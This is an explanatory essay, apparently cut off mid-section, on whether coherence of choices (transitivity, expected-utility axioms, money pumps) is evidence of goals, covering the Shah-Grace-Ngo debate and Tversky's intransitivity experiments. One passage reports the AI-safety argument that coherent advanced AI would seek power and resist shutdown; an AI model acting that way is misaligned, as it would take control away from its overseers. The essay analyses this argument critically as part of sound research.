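# Do systematic cognitive biases undermine coherence as evidence of goals or agency?

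## What coherence is, and why it is taken as a sign of a goal

In decision theory, a set of choices or preferences is coherent if it obeys stated rules of consistency. The best-known rule is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to also prefer tea to water. Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a theory of beliefs, desires and similar attitudes as much as of choice, in which what matters is how those attitudes fit together.

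People use this kind of fit to work out what others want. A man walks past two nearer shops to reach a bakery, comes back with bread, and on the day the bakery is shut walks on to the next one. His neighbours conclude that he wants bread, because that one aim accounts for everything he did. A goal, in this sense, is what an agent's choices tend to promote as circumstances change. The walk to the second bakery is important evidence because if he had gone home without bread that day, the neighbours might have put his walks down to habit.

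However, psychologists and economists have found over several decades that people often break the rules of coherence in predictable ways. A predictable departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm is called a cognitive bias. Yet people obviously have goals, so failing a test of coherence can't prove much about whether a goal is there. It is then fair to ask how much passing one proves.

### Preferences, utilities and the four axioms

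Economists usually say that an agent prefers one option to another if it would choose the first when both are available. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the agent chose when other options were available. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an option's outcome depends on chance, the number to compare is the option's expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

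In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a function exists. They considered lotteries, meaning options that yield particular outcomes with particular probabilities (a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome). The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out their conditions as four axioms, which come to this in plain words:

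- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers the first, or prefers the second, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both options leaves the preference alone. An agent that prefers an apple to a pear also prefers a coin flip between an apple and an orange to a coin flip between a pear and an orange.
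- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z beats Y, and Y beats some other mixture of X and Z. No outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it swamps everything else.

Independence is the axiom that people break most famously, in the gambles that the French economist Allais devised.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This is called a representation theorem because it shows that a pattern of preferences can be represented by numbers that carry the same information.

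An agent's utilities can be worked out by hand from its preferences. Suppose it likes a day at the sea best, dinner out second and an evening at home least. If the sea has a utility of 1 and home has 0, dinner's utility is the chance of the sea (with home otherwise) at which the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a certain dinner. If that chance is 60%, dinner has a utility of 0.6. These utilities predict the agent's other choices. A coin flip between the sea and dinner has an expected utility of 0.8, while a 75% chance of the sea with home otherwise has 0.75, so an agent that obeys the axioms takes the coin flip. The scale is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so doubling every utility and adding five would predict the same choices.

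The observer builds the numbers from the agent's preferences, and the proof doesn't require the agent to contain those numbers or calculate with them. According to the *Decision Theory* entry at Encyclopedia.com, such an agent evaluates acts "as if she were aiming to maximize expected utility". The inference from coherence to a goal drops the "as if". It reasons that the agent's choices obey the axioms, so some utility function fits them, and therefore the agent is after whatever that function ranks highly. The theorem proves only the first step, and most of what follows is about whether anything else can support the second.

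### Losing money by trading in circles

The usual argument for expecting an agent with a goal to obey the axioms is that breaking them can leave it worse off by its own standards. The argument uses a money pump, which is a series of trades that an agent with incoherent preferences would find acceptable one by one, but that together leave it with a sure loss.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with the simplest money pump. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which breaks transitivity. Say the agent starts with A and $100, and pays $1 for any swap to something it prefers. It swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, and ends up with A again and $97, having approved of every trade. After thirty-three rounds it has A and $1. (Gustafsson charges only for the last swap in the circle, which is already enough for a sure loss.) No utility function over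 A, B and C could produce these preferences, since A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* (2024) objects that this agent is short-sighted. The agent acts as though each swap were its last, when it could look at the whole sequence and decline to start. Philosophers who take money pumps seriously therefore try to show that the agent loses even when it knows every trade in advance. Gustafsson claims to have compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a less compelling one for continuity.

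Even if he is right, the money pump argument gives only limited support to the inference from coherence to goals. Three dollars is a loss only to an agent that cares about dollars, so the argument starts by assuming an agent that wants something, then shows how its wants should be arranged. This gives a reason to expect coherence from agents with goals, but it does not show how often agents without goals are coherent too.

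### Gaps in preference

Thornley thinks that even the first half, the step from goals to coherence, is much weaker than people suppose. He criticises an argument common among researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the standard version, they argue that theorems show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. They expect very capable AI systems to avoid such strategies, and so to maximise expected utility. They usually also conclude that these systems will seek power and resist shutdown.

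Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that a bettor whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a net loss, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Some readers complained that Thornley was arguing over a name. He replied that the premise is false whichever theorems are called "coherence theorems".

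The remaining arguments are money pumps, which rest on assumptions of their own. According to Thornley, the weak assumption is completeness. An agent can lack a strict preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. Adding a small bonus to one option shows which it is. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But many people would have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and would still have none if a dollar were added to the egg. This is a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

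A trader might be able to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent holds the egg and a dollar. It has no preference against swapping them for the album, so it might do so. It also has no preference against swapping the album for the egg alone, so it might then make that trade and end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't force it to make either trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy and has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album will refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows what trades are coming and can reason backwards from them, the policy protects it from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against a preference. Real agents seldom know what trades are coming, but Thornley replies that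 a loss can then be put down to ignorance and need not indicate a defect in the preferences.

The problem extends beyond completeness, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. The owner of the egg wants things and has a way to avoid ever being exploited, yet no utility function represents her preferences. So an agent with goals can violate at least one of the four axioms without any bias or mistake. Anyone who treats incoherence as a sign that an agent lacks goals therefore has to say which axiom it violated.

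### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Inference in the opposite direction, from coherence to a goal, faces an older problem about what counts as the same outcome. The philosopher John Broome illustrated it with a character called Maurice, who chooses visiting Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering over staying home because staying home would be cowardly. These choices appear circular. But Maurice can answer that staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, since only the first is cowardly. If they count as two outcomes, his choices are not circular.

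The defence is reasonable in his case, but any agent whose choices go in a circle can claim that the A it ended with differs from the A it began with. Broome's remedy was to allow a distinction between outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. This keeps transitivity from becoming an empty requirement, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, which choices alone don't provide.

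Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, extended the point to every possible agent in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). An agent's policy specifies what it would do after every possible history of the world. For any policy, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1, the highest possible score, at every step, so it maximises U whatever it does. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. All of them maximise expected utility on this construction, though hardly anyone would say that they have goals.

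Shah argues that these agents need not be stupid, since an agent could in principle predict the world superbly and never let its predictions affect what it does. He concedes that nobody would build such an agent, but the axioms of rationality don't rule it out. He makes an exception for agents that carry an explicit utility function and maximise it. He expects these to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone has managed to write down is probably fairly simple. The trick function U is far from simple. It copies the policy and assigns a 1 to whatever the policy does, so it provides no predictions that the policy did not already contain. Ronny Fernandez (2019), a critic of the argument, granted in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* that it is technically sound, but thought that it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

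Coherence might rule out some behaviour if "outcome" were defined more strictly. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) tests two definitions on the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If an outcome is a whole history of the world, the traveller may simply like round trips, and no observed behaviour could be incoherent. If an outcome is the state of the world at an instant, she has paid $150 to end up where she started, and her preferences are circular.

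People who call circular travel irrational seem to have snapshots in mind, but Ngo found problems with these too. They exclude ordinary goals, such as an author's wish for her book to have at least one reader every year for a thousand years. No snapshot settles whether she has succeeded, since the records might be lost or forged. Someone who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Even with snapshots, circular travel is not strictly incoherent, because the traveller comes back older and remembers the trip, and so never returns to exactly the same state. And no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function for life, so a change of mind can look like a contradiction.

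In practice people ignore the sunburn. A customer who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later looks inconsistent, although the second outcome includes a memory that the first lacked. Ngo's point is that the looking-past is ours: the observer sorts outcomes by the features that humans find important, and the axioms don't dictate the sorting. He concluded that formal coherence should give way, as a predictor of real behaviour, to a frankly subjective notion of goal-directedness. (He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the broad thrust.)

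That conclusion seems too pessimistic for experiments, though perhaps not for the behaviour of future machines. An experimenter who offers gambles for money can specify beforehand that outcomes count as the same if they pay the same amount, which makes it possible for subjects to fail a test of coherence. But the result then depends on that description of the outcomes, and a subject who cares about something other than money, such as not looking like a coward, may fail without making an error.

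### Whether incoherence gets repaired

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted Shah's conclusion but thought it was beside the point. His argument is about what coherence logically implies, while expectations about behaviour depend on probability. She wrote that saying no behaviour is strictly impossible for a coherent agent is "hardly saying anything". She also objected that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can rationalise its behaviour, since its actual preferences and beliefs may conflict.

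Grace's example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It takes a basic membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership without usable mornings, having started with a better one at $5. If the program's actual workings favour gym access, better memberships and saving money, but weigh these differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting something it favours, even though an observer could say that it just likes that sequence of purchases. If it can notice the waste and change, it has a reason to. Grace also sees outside pressure from designers who want a program that doesn't waste money and from competitors that waste less.

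She argues that the repairs would probably leave the creature's preferences close to where they started. A creature that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than come to value some exact sequence of trades. Since it then stops working against itself, it pushes harder in one direction, much as a car gets further when two drivers with different destinations stop swapping seats. So she thinks greater coherence tends to bring more goal-directed behaviour, though this is not guaranteed. She acknowledges that the pressure towards coherence has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that it may not affect a creature that has nothing like preferences. She is also not sure that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

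Ngo replied in the comments under Grace's post that her appeal to inner preferences only shifts the difficulty, because she describes them in terms of behaviour again, as whatever tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes across a range of circumstances. He compared utility to health points in a video game. One can prove theorems about health points, and they obviously have something to do with health, but a surgeon could not use them to design a liver.

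Shah's reply in the same thread narrowed the dispute considerably. His objection was to the step from being intelligent to caring about anything, and he had never denied that an agent that cares about things has reason to become more coherent. Grace proposed separating agents that weakly have goals (some drive toward something, at least sometimes) from agents that strongly have them (consistent and effective pursuit), and suggested that coherence pressure pushes agents from the weak kind toward the strong. Shah agreed that this argument made sense, though neither knew how strong the pressure is. Grace then wrote a summary page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which Shah approved. In it she grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

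Ngo's challenge still stands despite that agreement, at least in theory. But Grace's shift from implication to probability is the most useful part of the exchange for anyone asking what a record of choices is evidence of. If things with wants tend to get their inconsistencies repaired, coherent records should be more common among them than among some kinds of things without wants, and how much more common is a quantitative question.

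### How much a coherent record is worth

This number is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds one held before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards.

Suppose an agent chooses from every possible pair among six options, making fifteen choices in all. Its choices count as coherent if they are transitive. The agent might be pursuing a goal with human-like biases, choosing at random, or following a fixed habit, such as taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

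| Kind of agent | Coherent record | Incoherent record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased goal-seeker | 30% | 70% |
| Random chooser | 2% | 98% |
| Fixed habit | 90% | 10% |

The 30% and the 90% are made up. The 2% is about right for a chooser that flips a coin each time, since only 720 of the 32,768 possible records contain no circle. (With three options instead of six, coin flips would pass the test 75% of the time, so a short test is nearly worthless.)

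A coherent record favours the goal-seeker over the random chooser by 0.30/0.02, or 15 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then be about 94% confident of a goal. An incoherent record is weak evidence against a goal, since the ratio is 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, which would lower the same person's confidence from 50% to about 42%.

An incoherent record is weak evidence against a goal because goal-seekers have biases. If they were nearly free of biases and gave coherent records 95% of the time, an incoherent record would count about 20 to 1 against a goal. With biases, it counts only 1.4 to 1. Biases also reduce the weight of a coherent record as evidence for a goal, from about 48 to 1 to 15 to 1, but that is still considerable. On these figures, systematic biases weaken the inference from incoherence to "no goal" far more than the inference from coherence to a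 goal.

If we compare an agent that has a goal with one that follows the habit, instead of with the random chooser, the ratio for a coherent record is 0.30/0.90, or 1 to 3. Coherence is then evidence against a goal, and incoherence favors a goal by 7 to 1. The reason is that taking whatever comes first in the alphabet is perfectly transitive, as Shah's letter-"A" agent suggests, while people with aims are less consistent. If all three kinds of agent were equally likely at first, a coherent record would lower the probability of a goal from 33% to about 25%, and an incoherent one would raise it to about 39%.

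How strongly coherence supports the presence of a goal depends on what else could have produced the same record of choices. More choices of the same sort won't distinguish a goal from an equally orderly habit, but choices made in changed circumstances might. For example, if the options are renamed, a chooser that picks whatever comes first alphabetically will switch to different things, while one pursuing a goal will mostly keep choosing the same ones.

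### Bias, noise and three questions

The term "biased goal-seeker" covers two sources of failure, bias and noise. Cognitive bias pushes choices in a regular direction, while noise is variation with no regular direction between repetitions of the same problem, as when a shopper picks the red mug on Monday and the blue one on Tuesday for no reason that would recur. Noise alone can make a record of choices incoherent. An agent with a perfectly stable ranking that slips on one choice in ten has only about a 21% chance of making fifteen choices without a slip. Its chance of passing a transitivity test is somewhat higher, because some slips leave the record transitive.

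Noise and bias call for different remedies. If an observer asks a noisy agent each question many times and takes the majority answer, the random errors mostly cancel. Repetition doesn't remove a bias; it only establishes it more firmly. Someone who favours whatever is at the top of the menu will still do so on the fiftieth visit, and if the menu never changes, the bias will look like a consistent preference. But because a bias is regular, an observer may be able to learn it and correct for it.

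This leaves three questions that evidence can help answer. The evidence comes from gamblers, shoppers, foraging animals and, more recently, language models.

Whether incoherence counts against having a goal depends partly on how often agents with goals break a given coherence rule. It also depends on whether the violation comes from bias, noise, a gap in the agent's preferences, or a description of the outcomes that left out something the agent cared about.

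Whether coherence is evidence of a goal depends mostly on what else could explain it. Experimenters also have to measure coherence by degree, because almost no real record of choices is perfectly coherent. For spending choices, economists use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) as an exact test, and the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) to score how close a record comes to passing it.

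Even if an observer can tell from biased choices that a person has a goal, she may not be able to tell what it is. To correct for the person's biases, she must first know what they are. But to learn them from choices alone, she would seem to need to know the goal already, because the same choices can fit many different combinations of goal and biases.

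## Intransitive choices between gambles

In the 1960s the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for choices that break transitivity in a way an observer can predict. Several earlier experimenters had searched for circular preferences and found no significant cases. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, thought that nobody was likely to find any without a theory of where to look. His own theory led him to five gambles, in which the player wins either the prize or nothing:

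| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number, but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. A student could see at once that $5.00 is 25 cents more than $4.75, but could hardly tell a disc that was 7/24 black from one that was 8/24 black.

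Tversky expected some students to follow a rule of thumb he called a lexicographic semiorder, which is to take the bigger prize unless the chances of winning clearly differ, and in that case to take the better chance. Such a student takes A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, because neighbouring gambles have nearly the same chance of winning. But the student also takes E over A, because 11/24 of a disc is visibly more than 7/24.

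In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between A and E. Tversky kept the eight who chose the gamble with the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred E to A. They came back once a week for five weeks and made each of the ten possible comparisons twenty times in all. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

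He needed the repetitions because the students' choices were noisy, and he counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. He then tested whether these majority preferences were transitive, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Six of the eight students violated it, always in the direction he had predicted, and five did so significantly by his statistics. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but chose E over A 85% of the time.

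In an interview afterwards, another student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. Most of the students said people's choices are transitive and ought to be.

Tversky got similar results when he asked students to choose between imaginary college applicants, described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He selected 15 of 36 students and built a set of applicants for each, based on how large a difference in intellectual ability that student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the sets of three applicants produced circular choices. The best-fitting transitive account predicted 20%, and the rule of thumb predicted 30%. One student who was shown his circular choices said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but when Tversky explained the rule,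 the student called it a reasonable way to make choices.

Tversky was inclined to agree with him. Comparing two options one feature at a time is easier than working out the overall worth of each, and it usually gives a good answer. It goes wrong when somebody arranges the options to exploit it, as Tversky had done. He thought this could also happen outside the laboratory. A car buyer might add a radio, power steering and power brakes because each costs little compared with the car, then find that he would rather have the basic model than pay $504 for all three. But circular preferences depend heavily on how far apart the options are. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the circular pattern with the original gambles, and only 6 did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

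### Going in circles or changing one's mind

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) objected to inferring what a person prefers from what they usually choose. They describe an academic who lets a student offer her two meeting places at a time and always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching. On Mondays the alumni centre is nearest, followed by the library and then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over a term, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

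Her majority choices form a cycle, so she would fail Tversky's test. Yet she had a transitive ranking every day, and her goal, a short walk, never changed. The student thought she was inconsistent because he didn't know where she was teaching.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis, called a mixture model. Under this model, a person has several transitive rankings, each of which comes to mind with some fixed probability. On each trial, the person picks whichever option is higher in the ranking that comes to mind. The model allows any mixture of rankings, but some patterns of choice are still inconsistent with it.

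This is because a transitive ranking can't make the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" all true, since they form a circle. It can't make all three false either, since their reversals also form a circle. Every ranking therefore makes one or two of them true, so in any mixture of rankings their probabilities add up to between 1 and 2.

Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each. The sum is 1.8, which is within the limit, and a mixture of transitive rankings can produce these rates. For example, the person could use ABC, BCA or CAB 80% of the time and the reversed rankings, CBA, ACB or BAC, the other 20%, with the rankings in each group equally likely. A is above B in two of the first three rankings and one of the reversed three, so the person chooses A over B with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The other two comparisons come out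 the same. At 70% each, however, the sum is 2.1, and no mixture of transitive rankings can produce it.

The student who chose E over A 85% of the time also chose A over C 70% of the time and C over E 60% of the time. These add up to 2.15, which is over the limit. But each percentage comes from only twenty choices and could easily be off by ten points by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all ten of this student's percentages together and found that chance alone would produce a departure this large about a third of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight students violated the limits by a statistically significant amount. Because Tversky had picked the eight for their tendency to make circular choices, Regenwetter and colleagues suspected that even this violation could be due to chance.

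They also pointed out that Tversky's original statistics were wrong. Iverson and Falmagne had shown in 1985 that only one of his violations was significant, even by his own majority test. Few people noticed this correction. Regenwetter and colleagues counted over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in twenty years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

For their new experiment, they recruited 18 Illinois undergraduates without preselection. One set of gambles had Tversky's chances of winning with updated prizes, another had gambles with the same average winnings, and the third had gift certificates as prizes. Each student compared every pair in every set twenty times. Of the 54 records, two broke the limits significantly, and both came from the same student. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one would expect two or three such results even if every student fitted the model. The test was not too weak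 to find violations in general, since it detected about 77% of them in simulations with choice probabilities picked at random from outside the limits.

### Replies and later tests

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for intransitivity was weak, but showed that the new test can miss it completely. For example, someone could make all three comparisons in each of 100 rounds, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 rounds and reversing all three preferences in the other 34. The three proportions are each 0.66 and add up to 1.98, so this person passes the test even though their choices were intransitive in every round. Birnbaum concluded that researchers should look at the whole pattern of answers in each round, because the proportions don't preserve that information.

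The test also assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, like separate draws from an urn. Birnbaum checked this in the Illinois data and found that for 15 of the 18 students, rounds close together in time had more similar answers than rounds far apart. If closeness in time made no difference, a result this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.004. People seem to keep a ranking for a while and then drift to another. *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) objected that the false-alarm rates of Birnbaum's tests were unknown and that his findings did not replicate within participants. Birnbaum's rejoinder, *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (2013), says that Cha, Choi and colleagues nevertheless conceded that methods based on percentages misdiagnose his hypothetical examples.

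Birnbaum prefers to measure noise directly, by asking each question twice within a round. If a person has a settled preference and slips with probability e, the two answers disagree when exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 18% therefore means the person slips 10% of the time. This calculation doesn't assume that preferences are transitive, so it can separate truly circular preferences from mistakes. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) used this method on gambles like Tversky's. Birnbaum reports that in one condition with 327 participants, only an estimated 1% were truly intransitive over a set of three gambles.

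Other methods give higher figures. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews Bayesian analyses, which compare how well rival hypotheses predict the data. These analyses found strong evidence against the mixture model for three of Tversky's eight students and for about a quarter of the participants in four replications, at least one of which had also preselected its participants. In their own reanalysis, Ranyard and colleagues compared a version of Tversky's rule with a model in which the chooser ignores nothing and weighs the advantage in prize against the disadvantage in chance. The weighing model, which can also produce circles, fitted significantly better for about a fifth of all participants, so people may go in circles even when they take everything into account.

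Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choices to separate preferences from noise. They found that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity in two existing datasets could not be explained by any model with transitive preferences and noisy choices.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox in which each lottery in a circle is likely to pay more than the next. Suppose that lottery X pays $2, $4 or $9, Y pays $1, $6 or $8, and Z pays $3, $5 or $7, with equal chances. X pays more than Y in five of the nine possible combinations, as does Y against Z, and Z against X. Someone who always chooses the likelier winner will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, without any noise, misperception or change of mind. Butler and Pogrebna reported evidence of such circles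 in their experiment, and Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, says that a reanalysis by Birnbaum generally supported it.

These results suggest that most people's choices between simple gambles are close to transitive, and that a minority's are predictably intransitive. The size of that minority depends on the gambles, the participants and the statistical criterion for intransitivity, so the 1% and 25% figures estimate different things. Tversky's paper shows less about how common intransitivity is than its reputation suggests, but he was probably right that he could produce it.

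### Does having preferences require consistency?

In the mixture model, a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, and choices that seem circular reflect changes of mind. Some philosophers have argued that anyone who interprets another person has to make similar assumptions.

Donald Davidson ran choice experiments in the 1950s, and Tversky lists one that he carried out with the economist Jacob Marschak among those that found no significant intransitivity. Tversky also credits a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes with essentially his own example of the rule of thumb, in which an employer hires the more intelligent applicant unless the scores are close, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. So Davidson knew that a sensible-looking rule could lead to circular preferences.

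In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974) Davidson nevertheless doubted that we can clearly say what would convince us that someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A at one time. We recognise a preference by how it fits with the person's other preferences, beliefs and actions. If a man reaches for tea rather than coffee, we can conclude that he prefers tea only if we assume that he can tell them apart, thinks he may have either, and isn't trying to please his host. If someone's attitudes didn't fit together at all, we would have no grounds for attributing any of them. Philosophers call the policy of interpreting people as largely consistent and largely right the principle of charity. Davidson thought we couldn't interpret anyone without it.

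Daniel Dennett based a method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance, on a similar assumption. The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player can predict a computer's moves this way without knowing anything about its program. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires in the full sense. Where the method fails, the observer has to predict behaviour from how the thing works. Dennett discussed a boy at a lemonade stand who gives the wrong change, and doubted that there has to be a fact about exactly which false belief led to the mistake.

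L. Jonathan Cohen went further in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981). He argued that the standards of good reasoning rest ultimately on ordinary people's considered intuitions, since there is nothing else to test them against. A psychological theory of people's underlying competence rests on the same intuitions, so it can't show that competence to be irrational. He compared this with grammar, where speakers make slips when tired or distracted, but it makes no sense to say that English speakers as a whole are wrong about English. On his view, when an experiment seems to reveal irrationality, either the subjects made slips, lacked knowledge or were misled by a trick question, or the experimenter applied the wrong standard.

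Tversky's students fit this account only partly. They said that people should be transitive, so they broke their own standard, and Cohen could call their intransitive choices slips. But the student who said that he must have made a mistake also thought that the rule behind it was reasonable. His intuitions supported both transitivity and a rule that violates it. Cohen could say that he would give up one of them after enough reflection, but he might give up transitivity rather than the rule. And even if Cohen is right about competence, an observer who wants to know someone's goals has to infer them from the choices that the person actually makes, including the slips.

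Stephen Stich objected to Dennett and Cohen that we attribute beliefs and desires to irrational people all the time. Psychologists who study fallacies describe what their subjects believed and wanted, and readers have no trouble following. We understand a gambler who bets on red because black has come up five times, and part of understanding him is seeing his mistake. Stich suggested that to interpret others, we need them to resemble us. We make mistakes too, so people who make familiar mistakes are easy to understand.

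### Which kinds of disorder defeat interpretation

Tversky's gambles are a good test of this dispute because they let us compare systematic inconsistency with random inconsistency. A student might ignore differences of one or two steps on Tversky's scale of chances but act on differences of three or more. Five gambles form ten sets of three, and Ranyard and colleagues calculate that this student's choices would be circular in five of those sets. According to a formula that Tversky gives, that is the maximum possible with five options. A student who flipped a coin for each choice would average two and a half circular sets.

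The rule-follower is twice as disorderly as the coin-flipper when measured by circles, but an observer who knows the rule can predict all ten of the rule-follower's choices. To state the rule, the observer also has to attribute some stable wants to the rule-follower, such as more money and a better chance of winning. The coin-flipper's choices between the gambles give no grounds for attributing any wants.

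Charity therefore doesn't rule out local, predictable circles. Davidson's argument shows that we couldn't interpret someone whose attitudes were disordered throughout, but the rule-follower's attitudes are far less disordered than that. Dennett can also accept the case, because the student's wants explain why the money and the odds matter at all, and how the student compares discs explains the circle.

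On a stricter version of charity, nobody ever has circular preferences at a single moment. An interpreter can always maintain this by supposing that the student's ranking changes whenever a new pair of cards appears. But then no choices could count against it, just as none could count against Maurice once he was free to distinguish outcomes as finely as he liked. The mixture model avoids this problem by assuming that the ranking in force doesn't depend on which pair is shown. Under that assumption, a reliable sum of 2.1 would refute the strict version.

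Davidson still has a point about the gambles themselves, because the rule-following student has no favourite among the five. If the student starts with A and meets the others in alphabetical order, keeping the preferred gamble each time, A beats B and C but loses to D, which then beats E. If the student starts with E and meets them in reverse order, the student ends up with A. An observer who saw only the final choice would think the student had a favourite gamble, but which one would depend on the order of the cards. In both cases, the observer would be right to think that the student wanted to win money.

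## Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Tversky's students chose which gamble they would rather play from different pairs. Other psychologists used the same pair throughout but asked people both which bet they would rather play and what price they would put on each. One bet, for example, has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. On average they are worth almost the same, about $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the first, which is safer, but put a higher price on the second. This is called a preference reversal.

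This pattern is hard to fit with a utility function, because choosing and pricing are supposed to reveal the same ranking. Suppose a woman says that the long shot is worth exactly $6 to her and the safer bet exactly $3.50. If she prefers more money to less, she should choose the long shot, but she chooses the safer bet.

### From the laboratory to the casino

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted the effect after noticing that people's choices between gambles mostly followed the chances of winning, while their prices mostly followed the sums of money. It therefore seemed possible to build pairs in which people would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with such pairs. In the first, 173 male undergraduates chose between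 imaginary bets and, after about an hour of other work, stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. They also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and the ratings were as high when they went on to reverse as when they didn't, so they weren't torn between the bets even when they later reversed.

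In the second experiment, 66 students gave the highest price they would pay for a bet instead of the lowest at which they would sell it. This made people more cautious about long shots and reduced the reversals, but did not remove them.

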